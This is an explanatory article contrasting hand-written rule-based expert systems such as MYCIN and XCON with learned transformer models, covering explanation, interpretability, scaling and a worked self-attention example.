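# Transformers and rule-based systems: why learned models scale and why they are hard to explain

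## What are a rule-based system, a transformer and a black box?

A rule-based system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules written by people. Such systems were the leading form of applied artificial intelligence from the 1970s to the early 1990s. A transformer is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure sets from data. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and almost all of today's large language models use it, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

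Anyone who can read the rules of a small rule-based system can follow how it got from the facts to the conclusion. A large transformer contains billions of numbers, and nobody, including the engineers who trained it, can tell why it gave an answer by reading them. Yet transformers do far more than rule-based systems ever did, and they improve fairly predictably as they grow. People often call transformers "black boxes", a term that covers several different problems.

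### Facts, rules and an engine

A rule-based system has three parts: a working memory, a set of rules and an inference engine. The working memory stores facts about the current case. Each rule has a condition to test against those facts and a conclusion to add to them when the condition is met. The inference engine is a general-purpose program that tests the conditions and adds the conclusions. It contains no knowledge of the subject, so the same engine can handle bus passes or blood infections with different rules.

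Take three invented rules for a city welfare office:

1. IF a person is 66 or older THEN the person is a pensioner.
2. IF a person is a pensioner AND lives in the city THEN the person gets a free bus pass.
3. IF a person is a pensioner AND lives alone THEN the person gets a heating discount.

Ana is 71, lives in the city and lives alone. A *forward chaining* engine starts from these facts and adds whatever follows from them. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in lecture slides on knowledge representation, describe this as a repeating cycle. The engine finds every rule whose conditions the working memory satisfies (the "conflict set"), selects which of them to fire, and carries out the action, which changes the working memory. At the start only Rule 1 qualifies, so the engine adds "Ana is a pensioner". Now Rules 2 and 3 both qualify, so the engine must choose between them by some policy, such as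 their order on the page. It fires Rule 2, then Rule 3, and stops because nothing new follows.

*Backward chaining* starts with a question and works back to the facts. Suppose a clerk only wants to know whether Ana gets a bus pass. The engine finds Rule 2, which has that conclusion, and checks its two conditions. Ana's address is on file, but her pensioner status is not. Rule 1 can establish that status from her age, so the program prompts the clerk for her age. The engine doesn't use Rule 3, so nobody has to say whether Ana lives alone. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, prompted its users for information in this way. With either method, the engine can keep a *rule trace*, a record of which rules fired, in what order and on what facts. For the bus pass, the trace would list Rule 1 on Ana's age, then Rule 2 on her pensioner status and address.

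The two directions are a little harder to separate than this suggests. Brachman and Levesque distinguish the direction of the reasoning from the direction in which the engine follows a rule's arrow. A forward-chaining engine can work from a goal if its rules include goals, as in "IF the goal is to settle the bus pass THEN make it a goal to settle whether the person is a pensioner."

In principle, rules of this sort can compute anything that any other program can, but somebody has to write each one.

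### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network contains no such sentences. Everything in it is a number, and the numbers come in lists, or *vectors*. An input, whether a picture or a piece of text, enters as a vector *x*. A layer of the network multiplies the entries of *x* by *weights*, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function *f*, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, a basic layer computes

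*a* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a further list of them, and *a* is the resulting vector of *activations*. The next layer takes *a* as its input. Once training ends the weights stay put, while the activations change with every input.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the *loss*, and a method for reducing it, usually *gradient descent*. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, multiplies its input by *w*, and should turn 2 into 6. With *w* = 1 it outputs 2, so if the loss is the squared error, it is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to *w*, here −16, so the loss falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step reduces the loss to about 2.07. After enough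 steps, *w* comes very close to the correct value, 3, without a person having set it.

Training a real network applies the same procedure to all its weights at once, over a vast number of examples. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data, the loss and the step size, but not the values of the weights. This is what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mean when they write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

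A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Its loss is usually the *cross-entropy*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The data needs no labeling, because the text already contains the next tokens. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

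The transformer is one design for such a network. It alternates between self-attention layers and feed-forward layers. In a self-attention layer, each position in the text takes in a weighted mix of information from other positions. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately, using a calculation much like the formula above.

### Closing a quotation mark

Closing a string in the programming language Python is a very small task that suits both kinds of program. A "string" is literal text between single or double quotation marks, and the closing mark has to match the opening one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made this one of twenty tests for small transformers that they had trained on Python code. The model gets code in which a string has opened and has to predict which mark closes it. The two versions of the test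 differ only in the opening mark.

As a rule, the task takes one line:

IF a string is open AND it opened with mark *q* THEN close it with *q*.

A programmer can quickly write a rule that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and can check the rule by reading it. A language model isn't given this rule. It is trained on a lot of code in which the quotation marks match, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to put more probability on the mark that came next. Gao and colleagues worked out how one of their networks closes strings, but only after training it in an unusual way.

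Good test results would not have shown which method the network used. The string `"it's late"` opens with a double quotation mark and contains an apostrophe, which in Python is the same character as a single quotation mark. If the network had learned to close strings by copying the most recent mark instead of the opening one, it would get this string wrong but nearly every ordinary string right, and a test without apostrophes would never expose the error. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically while one relies on a robust computation and the other on a brittle shortcut.

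### What makes a box black

A system is a black box to a person who, with all the access and training they have, cannot work out how its inputs lead to its outputs. In software engineering, as Preece (2018) recalls in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, a black box is an opaque system and a "glass box" is a transparent one. This usage is too loose for neural networks because it leaves out the observer. An engineer with a copy of the model can print out every weight and activation and still not understand how it produces its outputs.

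By this definition, the same program can be a black box to one person and not to another, and for different reasons. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three such reasons in 2016. The first is secrecy. If a bank keeps its lending rules confidential, they are a black box to the applicant even if they are simple, and disclosing them would solve the problem. The second is a lack of technical training. An applicant who is given the source code of the bank's program may still not understand it, though a friend who can program could explain it. The third is opacity that remains even with full disclosure and technical training. An expert can have every weight and understand the mathematics, and still be unable to say why a particular input led to a particular output. This kind of opacity comes from the way learned models compute and from their size.

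A rule-based system can be secret or too technical for the people whose cases it decides. Only opacity that remains when experts have full access distinguishes a transformer from a rule-based system, and even that difference is one of degree. According to Preece, a trace of rule firings may or may not be informative to a developer or a user, whereas the weights of a multi-layer network are unlikely to be informative to anyone.

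### Three senses of transparency

"Transparent" is as ambiguous as "black box". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers used "transparent" and related terms without agreeing on what they meant, and he distinguished three meanings of transparency.

The strictest is *simulatability*. A model has it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. The welfare rules easily meet this standard. A transformer with a billion weights, which is small today, needs roughly a billion multiplications for each token. A person doing one per second without stopping would need about 32 years to produce one token. Lipton adds that a large model doesn't always take much work to run. In a decision tree, a branching series of questions, each case follows one path from the root to a leaf, so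 a person may be able to run a huge tree on one case even if the whole tree is too large to understand.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Hand-written rules tend to have this property because people write them in their own vocabulary. Lipton warns that in models that learn from data, an apparent meaning can be fragile. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the weight that ties vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

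*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. A transformer with published weights arguably meets this newer definition, since anyone can inspect each multiplication, but it does not meet Lipton's.

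Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This challenges the usual contrast between the two. He is plainly right about simulatability, since nobody can hold ten thousand interacting rules in mind. His argument is weaker for decomposability, because a person can still understand any one of those rules individually.

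### Faithful and plausible explanations

If a model is not transparent, people can still look for an explanation after the fact, which Lipton calls *post-hoc*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "The string opened with a double mark, so a double mark closes it" is a plausible explanation for the Python task. It is faithful only if the network's computation depends on the opening mark, so it would be false for the network that copies the latest mark.

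Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case here, because the judge would give it undeserved legal weight.

An explanation can help people work better without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against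 having people rate faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Post-hoc methods probably can't produce perfectly faithful explanations. An explanation simplifies the model, so on some inputs it will not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they still rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and that the results can vary by task and model.

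Even a faithful explanation may cover very little. LIME, a method that Preece describes, explains how a model classified one image. It alters patches of the image, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results to identify the patches that contributed to the classification. Barez and colleagues call LIME a form of "input attribution", which identifies the inputs that matter but not the computation that connects them to the output. In the Python task, a researcher could swap the opening quotation mark and see the prediction change. That would show that the mark mattered in that line of code, but not what the network does when an apostrophe intervenes or the string runs to three hundred words. Somebody who understood the whole model could predict what it would do in those cases before running them.

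The welfare office has both kinds of explanation. Ana's rule trace explains only the decision about her bus pass, and a clerk can read the three rules to see how the system treats everyone else.

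## How do rule-based systems explain themselves, and why did they stop growing?

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. It was an *expert system*, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) credits MYCIN as the first expert system with a real ability to explain itself.

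### A MYCIN consultation

MYCIN's rules resemble the welfare rules for Ana's bus pass, except that most of their conclusions are uncertain. In plain English, Rule 009 is:

IF the organism is Gram-negative AND it is a coccus THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

Gram staining is a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, defines it as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When the conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the factor by the certainty of the conditions. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, it combines them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). For example, Rule 543 gives 0.4 to *E. coli* as the cause of bacterial meningitis in a patient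 on steroids, and Rule 535 gives it 0.2 in an adult alcoholic. For an adult alcoholic on steroids, the combined factor is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

Scott and colleagues print part of a MYCIN consultation about an unidentified organism. At question 15, the program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and lists what it has already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rest of Rule 037: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

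When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and shows that Rule 003 uses the category to determine the organism's identity. To go down a level, the doctor types HOW and the number of an established fact, and MYCIN shows the source of that fact. The finding about oxygen came from Rule 027, while the doctor supplied the Gram stain at question 11.

The program produces all these answers by looking up a rule trace, which the Stanford group called the *history tree*. Each node of the tree is a goal, with the question or rules that MYCIN used to reach it and a record of which rules succeeded. In this consultation the top goal is the organism's identity. Below it are the Gram stain and the category, and below the category is the question about the hospital. The program reads up the tree from the current goal to answer WHY and down to answer HOW, then translates what it finds into English.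 MYCIN's programmers built all of its rules from 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so a new rule made from the same functions needed no separate description.

The tree can also show why something did not happen. In another consultation, a doctor asks whether MYCIN considered steroids. The program replies that Rule 543 could have used that fact, but its fourth condition was already false because Rule 395 had ruled steroids out. That conclusion traces back to the doctor's answer to question 23.

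These explanations are faithful in the sense of the previous section, since the program prints the very rules it is running. This faithfulness was partly accidental. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realized that doctors might find the rule useful in English, and another member, Randall Davis, turned the command into WHY and added HOW. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

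### What the trace leaves out

William Clancey, who had worked on these explanations, then tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students in a program called GUIDON. It went badly, and this changed his view of what the rules contained. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he points out that MYCIN can interpret WHY only as a question about which rule needs a fact and what that rule concludes. It can't tell a student why the rule is true.

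His example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolors the teeth. The rule doesn't include this reason because MYCIN can avoid the drug without it. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to ignore the rule. If the infection could kill the child and no other drug will work, the doctor can accept stained teeth. MYCIN can print the rule but has no information for judging when to break it.

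When Clancey pressed physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, very often they couldn't, or they gave slow and tentative rationalizations. The steps missing from the rules therefore couldn't be filled in just by asking the experts. An explanation also has no natural place to stop. A fuller account of tetracycline would explain how the drug binds to bone, then which ions take part, and then more of the chemistry. Most people are satisfied once they hear that it blackens teeth, because they already understand why that is bad.

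His other criticism concerns strategy. The full conditions of Rule 535, the rule about alcoholism, are:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about its cause.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of conditions in a MYCIN rule matters a great deal, although in logic the order of conditions joined by AND makes no difference. The engine tests conditions in the order they are written and turns each unknown one into a new goal. If conditions 4 and 5 were swapped, the program would ask a doctor treating a baby about the baby's drinking. The age condition is there to prevent that question, while the alcoholism condition is medical evidence, and nothing in the rule marks the difference. Conditions 1 to 3 make the program determine whether there is meningitis, then whether it is bacterial, and only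 then which bacterium is responsible. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible way to diagnose, but MYCIN contains no statement of that strategy, or even of the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Sometimes there is no strategy behind the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. A doctor might wonder why it asks about alcohol before steroids. The reason is that the alcohol rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is number 543.

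A rule trace records everything the program did, but it doesn't fully explain why those steps make sense, because the people who wrote the rules didn't include all their reasons.

### Writing the strategy down

Clancey and his colleagues responded by rebuilding MYCIN as NEOMYCIN. They took the strategy out of the medical rules and wrote it as separate *meta-rules*, rules about what to pursue next. One of them, which follows a meta-rule for common causes, is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". It doesn't mention any disease, so to apply it the program consults a taxonomy in which people have labeled certain organisms as unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The program adds these to its list of hypotheses and pursues them in turn. When it reaches a group for which a low white blood cell count would be evidence, it first asks the user a broader question, whether the patient's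 defenses are weakened in any way, much as a doctor would.

Because the strategy was now explicit, NEOMYCIN could, according to Lacave and Díez, explain both the chain of rules and the plan behind it. But *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes that a meta-rule that applies to every disease is too abstract to help a doctor with one patient, so the program must fill in the details of the case as well as translate the rule into English. The rebuilding also took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what those rules were for.

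NEOMYCIN dealt mainly with strategy. Clancey describes another program that supplied the missing medical reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the link between alcoholism and one type of meningitis, for instance, was that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the throat into the lungs. Clancey did not want the diagnostic program to reason this way, because doctors usually can't observe the intermediate steps and don't rely on them for ordinary cases.

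That choice gives up some of MYCIN's faithfulness. The story about the lungs helps a student, but the program did not use it to reach the diagnosis. Lacave and Díez describe a later prototype, REX, that goes further. It treats explaining as a separate task from reasoning and can include arguments that played no part in the solution, on the grounds that people do this when they explain how they solved a problem. So even in rule-based systems, a better explanation for the user could be a less accurate report of the computation.

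Lacave and Díez found in 2004 that most expert systems then in use gave poorer explanations than MYCIN.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Each of these improvements required people to write down more of what they knew, and this requirement limited what the systems could do. Researchers called it the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. A rule-based system gains a new ability only when somebody learns what an expert knows and writes it as rules. This takes long interviews and much trial and error, since experts often can't say how they reach their judgments.

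The work also gets harder as the rules accumulate, partly because rules have exceptions. A certain rash of small spots is evidence that *Neisseria* is causing a patient's meningitis. But leukemia can also cause the rash, so the rule has to check that the patient doesn't have leukemia. If there are larger purple patches as well, a virus becomes more likely, so the rule needs another condition. Each added condition is easy to read, but somebody has to think of it, usually after the program gets a case wrong.

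Rules also affect one another because they share a working memory. A new rule can trigger old ones or compete with them in the conflict set. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Nearly all of these pairs never interact, but a person who changes a rule has to know which ones do. This is harder because the purpose of a condition is often unclear. MYCIN's developers gradually let the term "significance" cover both evidence of infection and uncontaminated samples. The program still worked, but as Clancey notes, vague rules are hard to understand and modify.

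A rule-based system can fail completely in cases that its developers did not foresee. *Coccidioides* is a fungus that can cause meningitis, and Californian doctors associated it with travel to the San Joaquin Valley. Then freak winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco area and infected people who had not been to the valley. A doctor who knew how the disease spreads could work this out. MYCIN's rules linked the disease to the valley but did not include how it spreads, so they could not cover the new situation. The program would not necessarily have given any warning, either. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that the knowledge in systems like MYCIN often comes without any statement of its limits.

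### XCON

Rule-based systems were still useful. Their best-known commercial success was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered Digital's VAX-11 computers as collections of parts, and many orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that the program corrected the order and drew diagrams of how the roughly 90 components of a typical system fit together. Digital had used it regularly since January 1980, after several attempts to automate the job with conventional programs had failed. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and saved an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which doesn't give the basis for these figures.

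XCON grew quickly. It had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980, about 1,000 when Digital's staff took over its maintenance roughly a year later, and 2,500 by 1984, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of the project at Digital. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is about 3,100 rules a year, or about twelve every working day.

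Digital had not expected so much work. Its first maintenance group was mostly engineers who were not experts in artificial intelligence and did not know the program's language, and the group needed a year of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Polit considers maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. The company eventually set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train people to maintain such systems. The product knowledge was too complex for any one person to maintain, so the project divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialize. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it had become so difficult to change that Digital was rewriting it in a new language, RIME.

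Much of the change came from Digital's products, so the rules were only partly to blame. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar program that AT&T built for telephone equipment, and reports that the knowledge about certain products changed almost as fast as XCON's. The team had replaced rules as the main form of knowledge with structured descriptions of products that had simple rules attached. The software could detect many inconsistencies automatically, and the team found that the better organization made it much easier to keep up to date, although a person still had to enter each change.

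XCON, which configured computers, grew eightfold in seven years, but the added rules only covered more products and exceptions and did not enable it to do any other task. In contrast, language models' prediction error falls along fairly regular curves, called scaling laws, as engineers increase the models' size and training data. Researchers have never found a comparable curve for rule-based systems.

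### Cyc

XCON may have been too narrow. Douglas Lenat believed that expert systems broke down because they lacked common sense, and that with enough of it, a program could fall back on general knowledge and eventually learn by reading. In 1984 he began a project called Cyc to write that knowledge by hand in formal logic. It contains facts that people rarely state, such as that a person who has died stays dead.

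In a 1995 article on the project, Lenat estimated that about a hundred person-years of work had produced roughly a million hand-written axioms about some 100,000 concepts. The work continued for decades, and the collection grew to tens of millions of statements. Lenat had hoped that machine reading would replace manual entry around the mid-1990s, but it never did on a large scale.

Cyc found some commercial and government users, but its results are hard to assess because its developers published few comparisons with other systems. One exception was Project Halo, in which three teams, including Lenat's company Cycorp, encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and had their programs answer exam questions. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that the best program scored at about the passing level for an American Advanced Placement exam and that Cycorp's came third. The test covered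 a specialized field, so it is weak evidence about Cyc's common sense. Encoding the material cost around $10,000 per page, too much for anyone to extend the approach to everything that people write.

### Machine translation

Machine translation is a good way to compare rules with learning, because researchers have applied every major approach to the same task. The early systems consisted of dictionaries and grammar rules. Linguists wrote rules to analyze a sentence, convert its structure and produce a sentence in the other language. When a translation was wrong, they could trace the error to a particular entry and correct it, though the correction might cause errors in other sentences.

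In the late 1980s a group at IBM instead had a program estimate how likely each word was to translate another, using paired English and French sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Later statistical systems did this with short phrases. Their tables of phrases and probabilities were far too large for anyone to write by hand, but a person could still look up which phrases the program had used and what probability it had given each one.

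By 2005 the statistical systems were well ahead in a comparison run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It used BLEU, a score that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. For Arabic to English, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 and the system from Systran, a company known for its rule-based translators, scored 0.11. The gap in quality was smaller than these scores suggest. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that people could prefer Systran's output to that of statistical systems with higher BLEU scores, since rules can produce good sentences whose wording differs from the human translations.

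Neural networks came next. In 2016 Google reported that its new network made 60% fewer errors on average than its phrase-based system, as judged by people on simple isolated sentences. The network had no phrase table, so there was no longer a list of phrases to look up. Transformers replaced this kind of network within a few years.

General-purpose language models have since overtaken many programs trained specifically to translate. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's standard annual comparison, human evaluators ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in nine of eleven language pairs. The 2025 comparison deliberately used harder texts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most of the pairs that people evaluated. The organizers did not consider translation solved, particularly for languages with little training data.

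These comparisons used different texts and measures, so they can't be joined into a single curve. But the trend is clear, and it came with a loss of readability.

### The bitter lesson and a reply

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while but then holds back progress. He argued that general methods that use more and more computation eventually outperform these programs by a large margin, and gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep growing.

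The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and preparing their training data. People designed the successful computer vision networks to recognize an object wherever it appeared in an image, which built in human knowledge about the world, and they chose and labeled the training images. Brooks added that relying on ever more computation was expensive, used a lot of energy, and assumed that chips would keep improving as they had.

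Chess supports part of Sutton's case. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, relied on massive search, as he says, but people had also built a great deal of chess knowledge into the way it evaluated positions. People also designed the transformer. Translation supports a narrower version of Sutton's point, which is that people stopped supplying the content, the thousands of facts about grammar and vocabulary. That loss matters for explanation because MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW depended on content that people had written.

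Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. That may be good advice for somebody who only wants performance, but it is less helpful to a doctor or a judge who needs a reason for a system's answer.

### Where rules still do the work

Programs that calculate income tax still apply explicit rules, and the French tax authority has published the code of its own calculator. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck hardly exists for these programs, because a legislature has already written the rules and a program is right if it follows them. However, the programs still need maintenance. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) argued in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* that irregular and unpredictable changes in the law had limited the use of legal expert systems. Tax law also changes often,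 but the tax authority has to keep up with it anyway.

Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, use rules to simplify calculations, for example by replacing *x* + 0 with *x*. Such rules have exact meanings, so a computer can check whether they are correct in every case. In 2015, Nuno Lopes and colleagues checked more than 300 of the simplifications in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and found that eight were wrong. A computer could not check MYCIN's rule about alcoholics this way, because there is no formal definition of the right diagnosis.

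Hospitals use rules to warn doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. The facts arrive as entries in a patient's record, and the rules cover a limited list of known hazards. Roughly the same is true of tax calculation and compilers, where people can state in advance what counts as correct and the input comes in a form that a rule can test directly.

Clinical alerts fit this description least well, because whether a warning matters depends on the patient. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those overrides were mistakes, but many were sensible, since a rule that fires for every patient on a particular pair of drugs doesn't account for the doctor's reasons for prescribing both.

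## How does self-attention work?

To close a Python string correctly, a transformer has to use the opening quotation mark, even if it is hundreds of tokens back. Self-attention carries that information across the text. Earlier translation models added attention to a network that processed text one word at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) removed that network and called the result a transformer. Half of the new model processed a sentence, and the other half, the *decoder*, generated its translation. Most of today's language models keep only the decoder.

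### From tokens to vectors

Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own vector, whose values are learned during training along with the other weights. In the original transformer, the vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens and each vector had 512 numbers. The largest models use vectors with more than 10,000 numbers.

The program looks up the vector for each token and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. Attention compares the contents of vectors and ignores their order, so without the position vectors it could confuse "dog bites man" with "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. They also tried learned vectors, which gave nearly identical results.

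### One attention head by hand

A self-attention layer contains several *heads*, each with its own weights. At every position, a head multiplies the token's vector *x* by three tables of weights to get three shorter vectors, the *query* *W*<sub>Q</sub>*x*, the *key* *W*<sub>K</sub>*x* and the *value* *W*<sub>V</sub>*x*. A query works roughly like a search term, a key like the label on a file, and a value like the file's contents.

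The Python string `"'tis"` again has an apostrophe after its opening double quotation mark. In this example, the text so far has three tokens, `"`, `'` and `tis`, and the model has to predict the fourth. The query at `tis` in this invented head is (√2, √2). The first number in each value vector is evidence for a double closing mark, and the second is evidence for a single one.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score (divided by √2) | Weight | Value |
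|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | (1, 1) | 2√2 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| `'` | (1, 0) | √2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| `tis` | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

To compare the query with a key, the head multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. It divides each result by the square root of the vectors' length, here √2, which gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each of these by their total, 11.11. Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results:

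0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33)

The output contains more evidence for a double mark than for a single one, so it favors the right answer.

A real program does this for all positions together. It stacks the queries, keys and values into tables *Q*, *K* and *V* and computes

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

where *d* is the length of each query and key. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √*d* because scores tend to grow with the length of the vectors. If the entries are independent random numbers with a variance of 1, the products of queries and keys have a variance of *d*. With 64 entries, they typically differ by around 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores gives one token more than 99.9% of the weight. Softmax is almost flat there, so gradient descent has hardly any slope to follow. With a gap of 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

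A decoder also needs a *mask*, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity and so gives them a weight of zero. Without it, the model could learn to copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

The queries and keys determine only where a head gets its information, while the values determine what it passes on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies the two parts separately. In the example, changing the opening mark's value to (5, 0) would change the output but none of the three weights.

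### Several heads and a running sum

A single head averages everything into one output, which makes it hard to pick up different kinds of information at once. The original transformer therefore had eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. One head might find the opening quotation mark while another finds an unclosed bracket. Because each head is smaller, eight of them need about as much computation as one full-sized head.

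At each position, the feed-forward layer then computes

FFN(*x*) = *W*₂ max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

In the original transformer, *W*₁ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max function turns negative numbers into zero, and *W*₂ shrinks the result back to 512. These two tables contain about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as the eight heads together. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly moves and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

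Neither kind of layer replaces the vector at a position. Each adds its output to it:

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + FFN(*h*′)

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the *residual stream*. Suppose the vector at `tis` was (1, 2) before the attention layer. Each head has another table of weights that converts its output to the same length as the vectors in the stream. If that table leaves (0.76, 0.33) unchanged, the new vector is (1.76, 2.33). Later layers work from this sum, and information stays in it unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the program multiplies the final vector by one more table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

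Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual heads and feed-forward layers. This is slightly simplified, since transformers also rescale the vectors between steps to keep training stable, and the scale depends on the input.

### How attention differs from a rule

The rule for closing strings has an explicit condition that either holds or fails, whereas self-attention gives each token a weight. In the worked example, the apostrophe got a smaller weight but still contributed about a quarter of the blend. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero for a finite score, so in principle every earlier token has some influence on the result.

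MYCIN's certainty factors were also graded, but a person chose them and they were the same for every patient, whereas an attention head computes new weights for every text. More importantly, the conditions in MYCIN's rules had names. The tables used to compute a head's queries and keys are learned in training, and nothing in them is labeled "opening quotation mark", so researchers have to study the head to work out what it matches on.

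The residual stream, like a rule-based system's working memory, holds intermediate results for later steps. But the working memory contains statements such as "Ana is a pensioner", while the stream contains a list of numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the tables that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. The individual numbers therefore need not mean anything.

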